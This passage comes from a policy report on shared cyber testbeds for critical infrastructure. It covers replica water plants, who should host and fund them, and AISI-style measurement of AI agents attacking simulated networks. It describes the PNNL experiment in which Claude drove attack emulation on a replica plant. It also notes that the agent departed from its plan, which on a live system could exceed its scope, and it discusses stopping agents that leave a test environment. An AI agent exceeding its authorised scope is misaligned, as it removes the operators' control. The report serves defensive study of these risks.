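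According to Huddleston, CELR's users include infrastructure owners and operators, federal agencies, foreign partners, academics, equipment vendors, the contractors who install the vendors' products, and CISA itself. They use it for training, evaluating security products, and researching flaws and malware. Most of the publicity concerns training. In a typical exercise, staff invent a company with its own organisation chart and office computers, and an outside team scripts the attack. The defenders investigate while the attackers try to cause a physical effect, such as a change in the water level. Afterwards the two sides discuss what happened.

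Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Security Professionals Face Cyberattacks in Real-Time Trainings at PNNL* (2024) lists four training sessions that year, with a fifth expected. At that rate, visits to the laboratory will reach only a tiny share of the country's 152,000 water systems. However, utilities that have never sent anyone there can still use its results. SecurityWeek reports that CISA and a research institute run by the non-profit MITRE simulated attacks at CELR and used the techniques they found to build a downloadable industrial extension for Caldera, a free program that automates attack exercises.

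The Singapore University of Technology and Design has run a similar plant, a small working water-treatment testbed for security research called SWaT, since 2015. It has six treatment stages and real controllers, and produces about five US gallons of filtered water a minute. The university shares the plant differently, by giving other researchers data recorded during normal operation and staged attacks, which they use to test ways of detecting an intruder. Recordings cost almost nothing to share, but researchers cannot use them to see how the plant would respond to an attack that nobody staged.

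Idaho National Laboratory has a full-scale electric grid for testing. It took almost ten years and nearly $40 million to design and build, according to SpaceWar's *Idaho researchers unveil enhanced electric power grid test bed*. On the 890-square-mile desert site, staff can deliberately cause electrical faults on live lines in extreme weather. Companies, researchers and government agencies use the laboratory's test facilities to evaluate equipment before deploying it. Experienced line crews reconfigure the grid quickly, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Critical Infrastructure Test Range Complex (CITRC)* (2026), but this will always be slower than restoring a simulation from a saved file. A testbed would use such a site sparingly, to confirm that an attack that worked on a smaller model also trips a real breaker under load.

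### Copies of an operator's own system

None of the facilities above advertises exact copies of a utility's system as a routine service. The National Cyber Range comes closest, since its customers specify the test network and can plug in their own equipment. At CELR, engineers study real industrial sites and check their models' accuracy with companies, but the company attacked in an exercise is fictional.

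For engineers to copy its network, a utility would hand over the network layout, the programs on its controllers and a list of its software versions. The engineers would load these onto a virtual network or a replica and check that the result behaves like the original. VanPutte set DARPA the goal of turning any machine into an exact virtual version within four hours, and called it a really hard technical challenge. A water plant has many machines, and some run software that its maker no longer supplies.

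With a copy of its own network, a utility can test whether its settings would stop an attack, whereas a generic replica can give only an indication. But the copy goes out of date whenever somebody at the plant changes a setting, and it repeats every mistake in the utility's records. Replacing the utility's name and addresses with code names, as TIBER-EU does for banks, can reduce some of the risk of theft, but a thief who knew the region might still recognise an unusual layout.

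### PNNL's experiment with Claude

PNNL's work in summer 2025, which targeted CELR's water-treatment plant, is the clearest public case of an AI agent attacking a replica of an essential service. PNNL used ALOHA, a harness that connects a model, in this case Claude Sonnet 4, to attack tools and to Caldera. Loc Truong, a data scientist at the laboratory, received funding in late 2024 and built a prototype in early 2025, according to IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries* (2026).

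ALOHA was meant to recreate known attacks so that defenders could practise against them. After a real intrusion, defenders usually receive a written report, which somebody has to turn back into a working attack before anyone can test a repair. With ALOHA, a person enters the report in plain English and the agent does most of the conversion. In one test the agent generated a million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces.

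Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that the attack estimated to take three hours to rebuild, instead of several weeks, had more than 100 steps, and that rebuilding such an attack by hand can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Truong's colleague Kristopher Willis said in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* that rebuilding the methods in a leaked manual from the Conti ransomware group once took a person 20 to 30 days. He said ALOHA does it in about an hour.

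Public accounts differ on what the three hours covered. Anthropic says they were spent reconstructing the attack, PNNL says defending against it, and SIGNAL Media says carrying out the attack sequences. Defence would normally take the longest of the three because people have to decide what to change. Anthropic's version is the safest reading, since PNNL also compares the three hours with the weeks needed for reconstruction.

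The "weeks" are also an estimate, as nobody reported timing a human team on the same attack. The time saved is probably still large, because even if a specialist needed only one 40-hour week, three hours would be about 13 times faster. That figure leaves out the months the team spent building ALOHA, which matter less each time somebody reuses it.

Testbed managers would want to know whether the agent can devise an attack, but the experiment did not test this because the agent started from a description of one. None of the accounts describes how the agent first got into the network. *Bounty Hunter* (2025), a paper on automated attack exercises, criticises Caldera and similar tools for starting after the break-in. ALOHA adds tools to Caldera, but its makers do not claim to have filled this gap. Automating entry is hard in other projects too. In one scenario in *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation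 in Industrial Environments* (2026), Caldera carried out a multi-stage attack on an industrial testbed, but people had to handle the phishing email that began it.

The accounts also omit whether a blue team was watching for the agent, and whether the attack caused any of the physical failures that the plant can reproduce. ALOHA's performance on one water plant may not carry over to a dam or a substation, and PNNL describes testing it on other kinds of system as an important next step. Claude Sonnet 4, which the project used, was no longer among Anthropic's frontier models when the company described the project, and a newer model might do much better with the same harness.

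PNNL does not appear to have published a technical report. A useful one would give the number of runs, the share that reached the objective, what help people provided and the state of the plant at the end. It would also explain how the harness connected to the model. PNNL describes the attack environment as isolated and offline, but a laboratory cannot simply download Claude, so the harness presumably had some link to a computer elsewhere.

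A testbed should also record how an agent behaves, not just whether its attack succeeds. Truong says the agent went outside the original plan when it switched techniques after a tool failed. The researchers welcomed this because the agent was attacking a replica and they wanted it to adapt. On a live system, the same behavior could take an agent beyond its scope.

### Stormbreaker's two methods

The Department of Energy runs two testbeds at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that focus on AI systems rather than on any one plant. Mjölnir attacks each AI model in the same way, so a utility can see which one is hardest to fool and by how much. It is open to the energy industry, research institutions and other qualified organisations. Stormbreaker serves much the same groups, and the department invites interested organisations to write in.

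Stormbreaker's designers were dissatisfied with ordinary benchmarks, which give different models the same fixed set of tasks. The department lists six things that affect an AI agent's performance: the model, the system's instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on particular skills, the tools and the target environment. A benchmark that changes only the model doesn't show how the other five affect performance.

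Configuration transfer means changing one or more of these and measuring the difference. Suppose an agent reaches the pump controls of the example range in eight out of ten runs. Staff then add a barrier between the office network and the control network, change nothing else, and the agent succeeds in only two out of ten. Chance would seldom produce so large a gap, so the barrier probably helped. A fall from eight to six would be weak evidence that it did.

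In limit discovery, staff make a scenario harder until the agent fails. On the example range, the agent might start with a working password for the control network. In later rounds, staff would take away the password, repair the known flaws and then separate the networks. The level at which the agent fails shows how much protection a utility needs against that agent. This limit applies only to the model and harness tested, since a newer model or a better harness could move it. A later level may also be easier for the agent than an earlier one, so an agent that fails the fourth level could still pass the fifth.

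Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With three options for each of the six factors, there are 729 combinations, and ten three-hour runs of each would take one plant two and a half years of continuous operation. Changing one factor at a time needs only 13 configurations and 130 runs, or a little over 16 days, but it would miss cases in which a new tool helps only an agent with better instructions. Ten virtual copies running in parallel could finish those 130 runs in under two days.

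These figures make virtual networks the better choice for most of the work. The department does not say whether Stormbreaker's environments include physical equipment. If they are entirely virtual, a utility would still need a physical replica to find out whether a successful attack damages anything.

### What twelve utilities would save by sharing

The dollar figures for the example range are invented, but they give a rough idea of the economics. A replica water plant costs $2 million to build and $500,000 a year to staff and maintain, so a utility that built its own would spend $4.5 million over five years. The shared plant costs the same to build but needs a larger team, a few extra controllers for the three utilities with different equipment, and $50,000 a year per utility to load and check that utility's settings.

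| Five-year cost (invented) | Twelve separate plants | One shared plant |
|---|---|---|
| Building the replica | $24 million | $2 million |
| Staff and maintenance | $30 million | $6 million |
| Extra controllers | none | $0.1 million |
| Loading each utility's settings | included in staff costs | $3 million |
| Total | $54 million | $11.1 million |
| Per utility, per year | $900,000 | $185,000 |

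Sharing saves almost $43 million, or about 79%. The staffing cost is a guess, but even if the shared team cost twice as much, the total would be $17.1 million, less than a third of the cost of separate plants.

Nobody would get the $43 million back, however, because hardly any small utility would build its own replica plant. For most of the twelve, the alternative is no replica at all, and $185,000 a year is a lot for a town with one treatment plant. The range therefore has to justify its cost of about $2.2 million a year through the flaws it finds. If each flaw found in the common controller is worth $50,000 to each of the nine utilities that use it, the range would need to find five a year to cover that cost.

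If at least 45 utilities use the controller and act on the findings, finding one flaw a year covers the testbed's cost. A testbed that serves only twelve neighbouring utilities is therefore hard to justify on these numbers, but it could easily pay for itself if it shared its findings with every owner of the same equipment. This calculation includes only flaws that owners can and do fix, and it excludes the value of training.

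Time on the plant is limited too. If each visit takes eight working days to load settings, run attacks and restore the equipment, one plant can handle about 31 visits in a year of 250 working days. Twelve utilities could each visit twice, the second time to check their repairs, which would leave 58 days for training and maintenance. A national programme would need several plants, or would have to do most of its testing on virtual copies.

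The example range should therefore probably start with virtual copies of all twelve networks and a bench of real controllers, one of each make in use. Agents could attack the copies many times, and staff could check on the bench whether an attack that worked on an emulated controller also worked on the real one. The full plant would come later, for the few attacks that also work on the real controllers and for operators who need to practise running a plant by hand. This would delay the most expensive purchase until the members know which failures they need to study, but they would learn little in the first year about what an attack does to the water.

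## Deciding who runs the testbed and who may use it

Even if the twelve utilities in the example range agreed to start with virtual copies and a bench of controllers, they could still disagree about who is in charge. Somebody has to host the equipment, admit operators, choose the AI models, decide who sees the results, stop a run that goes wrong and pay for it all. One body could take on all these responsibilities, but each obvious candidate is badly suited to at least one of them. Governments have also begun to assign some of these powers, mainly to control the release of frontier models, and a testbed would have to accommodate those arrangements.

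### The American order of June 2026

Most of the US arrangements come from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process to test how well AI models can hack. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks, has the most power. Its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

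The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. The order also set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, and made AI-assisted hacking a priority for prosecutors.

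The 30 days were a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Thirty days would be tight for a shared testbed. A visit to the example range's plant takes eight working days, so only two of the twelve utilities could test against a new model there before its release. Virtual copies would let all twelve do so, but the order does not mention testbeds, and it is unclear whether a laboratory could use the government's access on behalf of utilities.

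The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But sources for Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said that AI firms, including those three, had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. Both accounts could be right if the final version differed from the draft.

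In practice the government has not relied on companies to volunteer. In June it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company had tightened their security, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that it also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The order's ban on compulsory licensing applies only to its section on frontier models, and export controls rest on other laws. By December the NSA was occasionally slowing unreleased models, and the administration had rejected or pulled back several, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

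The intelligence agencies gained further influence in the autumn. In September, six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it started work with a 120-day deadline, which would fall around February 2027. The task force is supposed to consult critical infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), so it is an obvious place for utilities to ask for a testbed.

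The United States also has a civilian body that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, which a testbed would also need.

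### How Britain and the EU divide the work

In Britain, AISI measures what frontier models can do. It belongs to the government's science and technology department and has no authority over utilities or banks. The NCSC advises operators and helps them after serious attacks. The Bank of England and the other financial regulators run CBEST, and the Bank draws on AISI's findings.

This arrangement separates the people who measure models from the people who judge firms. AISI can establish that a model completes a long attack on a simulated company, and the NCSC can warn water companies about it. But neither has the job of running that model against a copy of one water company's network and sharing the lessons with the other companies.

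In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets each member state name a single authority for threat-led penetration tests in its financial sector. If a state does not, its ordinary financial supervisors keep the task. These authorities oversee the tests but do not own a test range or employ the attackers. On this model, a public body would admit operators to the testbed and certify results, and a separate contractor would host it. DORA covers only finance, so a water company has no such authority.

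### Proposals for a joint testbed

Few people have publicly proposed anything close to a shared national testbed. The clearest call came from a US think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro (2026) asked for "joint AI security-testing environments" in which agencies and AI companies would "evaluate models against realistic cyber-attack scenarios". They give the idea only part of one sentence, alongside shared threat intelligence and regularly updated security frameworks. They want infrastructure operators involved in the wider effort, but they do not discuss who would host the environments or whether operators would see the results.

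The closest bill in Congress is *H.R. 7696* (2026), which Pablo Hernández, Puerto Rico's delegate, introduced in February with two colleagues. It would give national laboratories and universities grants to build secure testbeds that simulate attacks on the scale of an electricity grid. The bill went to the House Homeland Security Committee, on which Hernández sits.

Other proposals use the word "testbed" more loosely. A draft House bill from June would have the Energy Department, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation coordinate a testbed programme with the national laboratories and private companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The programme is listed among measures to keep American research ahead, so attack ranges are probably not its main purpose. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future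 of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) includes both provisions on CAISI and an interagency testbed programme, and one of the testbeds it names is for discovering new materials. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) published a bill that would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and allow testing of frontier models before release. NIST already runs a secure testbed for AI models, but chose image analysis for its first three tasks.

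In Britain the closest plan is the NCSC's Cyber Shield, which would not use replicas.

### Who hosts

| Candidate | Examples | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | NSA, GCHQ | Skilled attackers, secure sites and early access to models | Also breaks into foreign networks, and publishes little |
| Civilian cyber agency | CISA | Exists to help operators, and already owns replicas | Has lost many staff |
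| Energy laboratory | PNNL, Idaho, Lawrence Livermore | Has the plants and the engineers | Attractive to spies, and knows energy better than finance |
| AI institute | CAISI, AISI | Has agreements with developers and experience of testing models | Has no industrial plants and few links with utilities |
| Sector regulator | Bank of England, EPA | Can require tests and check repairs | Operators may hide weaknesses from it |
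| Independent body | A non-profit such as MITRE | Neither punishes operators nor attacks foreign networks | Has no legal powers and needs a sponsor |

VandeHei makes the case for the NSA, calling it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models. That may be true of the hardest problems, such as threats to encryption, but a testbed for utilities needs less skill and fewer staff. CAISI has evaluated dozens of models, and PNNL used a commercial model to attack a replica water plant.

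The stronger objection to the NSA is that it has a use for unrepaired flaws. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* cites New York Times reporting that the agency has used Anthropic's Mythos both to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A flaw in a controller sold worldwide would be useful for both. The NSA's defenders can point to the government's formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, and to the public warning about Siemens controllers that the agency signed in August, though that warning concerned attacks already under way. A flaw that only the NSA knows about is harder to give up, and a utility that supplied its settings would have no way to check what the agency decided. Britain has the same difficulty because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence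 agency.

CISA has no such conflict, but it lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. The administration presented the cuts as a return to the agency's core mission, which includes protecting infrastructure, and the June order gave CISA new work with operators. The cuts would affect CISA's CELR replicas less than its advice to utilities, because PNNL and Idaho National Laboratory run most of the replicas. A smaller CISA could therefore sponsor a testbed, though it might struggle to recruit small utilities or help them afterwards.

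CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that partnerships with AI companies give spies more ways into the national laboratories, because data then passes between organisations with uneven security. At a nuclear weapons laboratory, the government could mistake a theft of commercial secrets for an attack on the weapons programme and retaliate too strongly. This risk applies directly to Lawrence Livermore, which hosts Stormbreaker, and less to PNNL, which is not a weapons laboratory. CSIS recommends strictly checking who gets access to laboratory data and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories, and a testbed could adopt both rules.

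A sector regulator would make an awkward host because utilities that fear a fine will send in their tidiest settings rather than the ones they normally use. The ECB urges authorities to keep a firm's supervisors out of its test for the same reason. An independent non-profit would avoid this problem but would need years to acquire the plant, staff and security clearances. For the example range, the best choice is probably PNNL as host with CISA as sponsor, because the two already run CELR this way.

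### Who admits operators

The June order directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But the developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access, and a small utility has little influence over either.

The makers and users of control systems were already left out once, when Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to major technology and finance firms through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in critical software. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout* reports that representatives of the operational technology (OT) industry complained at private meetings, according to four people. One of the four said that the people who decided on access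 "weren't thinking in those terms". Two said that efforts to include OT firms were under way. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, responded to the wider demand for access by saying that access alone does not repair anything and that firms must first decide what to patch.

Both sides have a point, and a testbed would partly settle the dispute. A utility could send its settings to the host, which would run the model and return the findings. That way, the developer would not have to trust hundreds of utilities with a dangerous model, and the utilities would not need staff to operate it. They would still need help with Kaiser's question of where to start.

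If AI developers chose the operators, they would probably put large, familiar companies first. A regulator could make attendance compulsory, as DORA does for some financial firms, but operators would again fear punishment. CISA could instead publish its selection criteria and give priority to equipment used by many utilities. In the example range, the nine utilities with the common controller would go first, and the rules should reserve some plant time for the other three.

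Deciding whether to admit foreign partners is harder. CELR already admits some, and NIST reports that CAISI has conducted a joint exercise with AISI. Allies also use the same makes of controller, so they could share the cost and find flaws that Americans miss. But each new partner could also leak information, and the US government feared in June that foreign adversaries would use Fable to attack American infrastructure. Allies were among those waiting to see the voluntary framework, according to Axios. They could receive findings without access to the models, but a British water company may be reluctant to send its network plans to an American host. Allied countries would probably do better to run their own testbeds and exchange results.

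### Who admits models

AI companies can refuse to let a testbed use their unreleased models, because CAISI's agreements and the June framework are both voluntary. But they have reason to cooperate, since the government has shown that it can delay a release. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he did not disclose whether any developer had given it an unreleased one.

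Access that depends on goodwill can be lost in an unrelated dispute. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to ease its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the White House ordered the whole government to phase out the company's products. A federal judge temporarily blocked these measures. In June parts of the NSA, the agency best placed to get a frontier model, lost access to Mythos 5. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connected the loss to this dispute, but Defense One later attributed it to the export-control dispute.

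If a testbed lost access to a model halfway through a series of runs, it could not switch to a different model and still complete the comparison. Its contracts should therefore guarantee a fixed version of the model for the whole series and require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it. A national security directive, also issued in June, encouraged agencies to buy from several suppliers, and a testbed should do the same.

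Open-weight models would be a useful reserve for a testbed, because no company can withdraw them. The White House told developers in August that the voluntary programme would exclude these models. That is a serious omission for anyone worried about attackers, who can use them too. A testbed could include them without asking permission, provided its sponsor did not adopt the same exclusion.

Using the NSA's list of covered models to decide which ones to test would be a mistake. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained in Breaking Defense (2026) that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark that puts a model on the list, although they can decline to hand the model over. Secrecy may be justified, because a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to score below the threshold. But if the testbed relied on the list, operators would not know why it had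 used one model and not another. AISI or CAISI would be better placed to negotiate access. The host would then choose from the available models and publish its reasons.

### Who sees the results

The June order classifies the benchmarking process, and developers receive its assessments only "as appropriate". Operators have no stated right to them. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified process with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI systems by risk are public.

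The secrecy extends beyond classified material. The order did not classify the voluntary framework, but a White House official told Axios that unclassified information did not have to be broadcast to everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology with secret, voluntary rules.

CAISI's work has raised the same argument. After newspapers reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) supports the NSA's role but asks that CAISI work alongside it and publish where possible, because open findings help other researchers. Publication did not stop altogether, since NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June,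 a week after the first report. But that assessment is little help to a utility that wants to know what the newest American models could do to its pumps.

Some of a testbed's results have to stay secret because attackers could use them. But the staff of a small water plant seldom have security clearances, so if the findings were classified, the plant's operator could not read them or share them with the contractor who maintains its controller.

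The host can usually tell owners how to protect their plants without revealing the attack method. The public warning in August about Siemens controllers, which the NSA helped write, still told owners what to do. In the example range, a utility would get the full record of attacks on its own settings. The eight other utilities with the same controller would learn which model had failed, what happened to the plant and how to protect their own, but not whose settings were on the replica. The AI developer would see how its model behaved but not the names of the utilities. A regulator would receive only combined figures, unless a utility refused to repair something that endangered the public.

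If the NSA hosted the testbed, everything would naturally start out classified, and someone would have to argue for each release. A civilian host could open findings to members from the start and give an intelligence agency a few days to object. A shared testbed needs the second arrangement because operators must receive the findings to act on them.

### Who can order a stop

In CBEST and TIBER-EU, the control team can halt the attack because the firm's own services are at risk. On a replica, the main reasons to stop are that an agent may be leaving the test environment or has found something too dangerous to pursue. The staff member watching the run is best placed to judge this quickly and should be able to end it without asking permission.

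The person with authority to stop an experiment should not be on the team running the attack. Researchers who have spent weeks preparing an experiment will be tempted to let it continue to see what the agent does next. A duty officer who reports to the host's safety office would have less reason to wait. A participating utility should also be able to withdraw its settings at any time, even if this ruins a series of runs.

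Outside bodies can hold powers that take longer to use. The AI developer can cut off a model running on its own servers but may not know what is happening inside the range. After an incident, a government agency could suspend a model from the testbed or close the whole facility. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Representative Lieu, describes a bill that would let regulators respond to a threat in stages, by throttling a model's abilities, limiting access, suspending operations or ordering a complete shutdown. The bill would also require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, and preserve records for investigators.

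None of these bodies could react within seconds, and the NSA's reported power to slow unreleased models applies to their release, not to a test in progress. They are better suited to deciding when testing may resume. The host's sponsor should make that decision, because the host has an interest in restarting quickly.

### Who pays

The June order provides no new money. It directs the White House budget office to find existing grants for applicants developing advanced AI tools to detect flaws, and makes everything else subject to available funds. A testbed would therefore need a budget from Congress, fees from its members or contributions from industry.

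Kertai and Castro propose a one-time $500 million matching credit for work that uses frontier models to find and reduce flaws in critical or widely used systems. They justify it by citing the tens of billions of dollars that cyberattacks cost the United States each year, but that total does not show how much of the loss the programme would prevent. Members would also have to pay their own share under a matching scheme. If the government paid half, each utility in the example range would still owe $92,500 a year.

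Accounts differ on how much spending H.R. 7696 would authorise. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 7696 Introduced* (2026) gives $100 million a year through 2030 and predicts substantial opposition to the cost, while LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service, gives $100 million in total for 2026 to 2030. The example range has an invented five-year cost of $11.1 million, so the smaller sum would pay for nine such ranges and the larger for 45. Even if the bill passed, Congress would have to approve the money in a separate vote.

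Whoever pays will want a say in what the testbed does. AI companies could easily afford it and would learn a lot about their models, but a testbed that depended on their money would be slow to publish results that embarrassed them. Controller manufacturers would have the same interest in hiding flaws in their products. High membership fees would exclude the small towns that most need help. Central funding, as at the National Cyber Range, avoids most of these problems. For the example range, the government would pay for the shared plant and its staff, about $8 million over five years. Each utility would pay the $50,000 a year it costs to load and check its settings, with a waiver for the smallest.

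## Measuring what an AI attacker can do

The utilities that share the example range will want to know how often an AI agent could take over a plant that uses their settings. The host can only give them a success rate from repeated runs, which depends on where the agent starts, how much computation it may use, what counts as success and how many times the staff repeat the attack. AISI has published the most complete official results of this kind. Its methods are a good model for a testbed, but its scores are easy to misread.

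### Setting up and scoring a run

A run is one attempt by one agent to reach a goal on a freshly reset range. AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 computers in four zones. The agent starts with no passwords, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The agent has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from machine to machine to reach a protected database.

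The starting position, or foothold, determines which part of an attack the test measures. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains that the institute's ranges begin at initial network access, so they leave out the phishing email or stolen password that a real intruder may need first. A utility might want a different foothold. The intruders who attacked American water utilities that same month reached controllers directly from the internet, so a test that copied them would start at a controller and skip the office network.

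Designers divide the attack into ordered steps, each of which makes the next possible. The Last Ones has 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, groups them into nine milestones and credits the agent with each one it reaches. Staff can then report how many runs reached the final goal, called full completion, or the average number of steps completed per run.

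These scores can give very different impressions of the same agent. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. Some runs took the whole network and others stopped around the middle, but the average alone might suggest that every run got about two-thirds of the way.

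For weak models, the mean number of steps completed is more useful than the full-completion rate, because it rises as they improve, while the completion rate stays at zero until they finish an attack. But the steps are not equally hard, and an agent stuck at step 12 gets no credit for skills it would have used at step 20. This distorted the early results on Cooling Tower, AISI's seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish it, but the model had got stuck in the part of the range that imitates ordinary office computing. AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking operational technology (OT). A testbed could avoid this problem by running each scenario from several starting points, including one inside the control network.

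Each run also has a token budget, a cap on the amount of text the model may process. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges. No current model can process that much at once, so the harness periodically condenses the record of earlier work. AISI found that models were still making progress as they approached the cap, so an agent that fails at 100 million tokens might succeed at 200 million.

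A test's budget should reflect what a real attacker would spend. According to AISI, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The estimated cost is $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal who hopes for a large ransom would not give up after spending $85, so a testbed that stops there to save money will underestimate what that criminal can do.

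Estimates of how long a task would take a human give a sense of how hard it is. AISI thinks an expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones. It uses a more systematic measure for its narrow hacking tasks, each of which tests one skill. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates the length of task, in expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was 16 minutes, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. In February AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

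AISI based these estimates on timed human experts for just over a third of the tasks and on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could not measure the upper limit of its ability. A testbed can use expert hours to describe a scenario to a utility's managers, but it should not use them to predict how long an agent will take.

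### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In the institute's paper on the two ranges, Folkerts and colleagues (2026) compared models at a fixed budget of 10 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, which is still less than a third of the total.

The April results used ten times the token budget. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. The extra tokens added about six steps to Opus 4.6's average, which is also the gap between Opus 4.6 and the much stronger Mythos Preview. Comparing published scores therefore requires checking that the budgets match.

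AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. In May AISI reported that this version had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The April evaluation is therefore out of date as evidence that AI cannot complete an industrial attack.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete runs | True success rates that fit the result |
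|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

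The April and May ranges were easy in several respects. AISI describes them as small, undefended networks. Their designers planted the weaknesses and arranged them into a route, so a persistent agent always had a weakness to find.

### Zero Energy

In December AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, not a power company as its name might suggest. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The range has separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on the computers that blocks suspicious activity. The designers did not plant an attack route through it.

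The agents began on a machine with network access but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI's researchers saw the successful models form hypotheses, test them and build or repair their own tools, behaviour they had not seen on earlier ranges.

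According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to hold for much longer.

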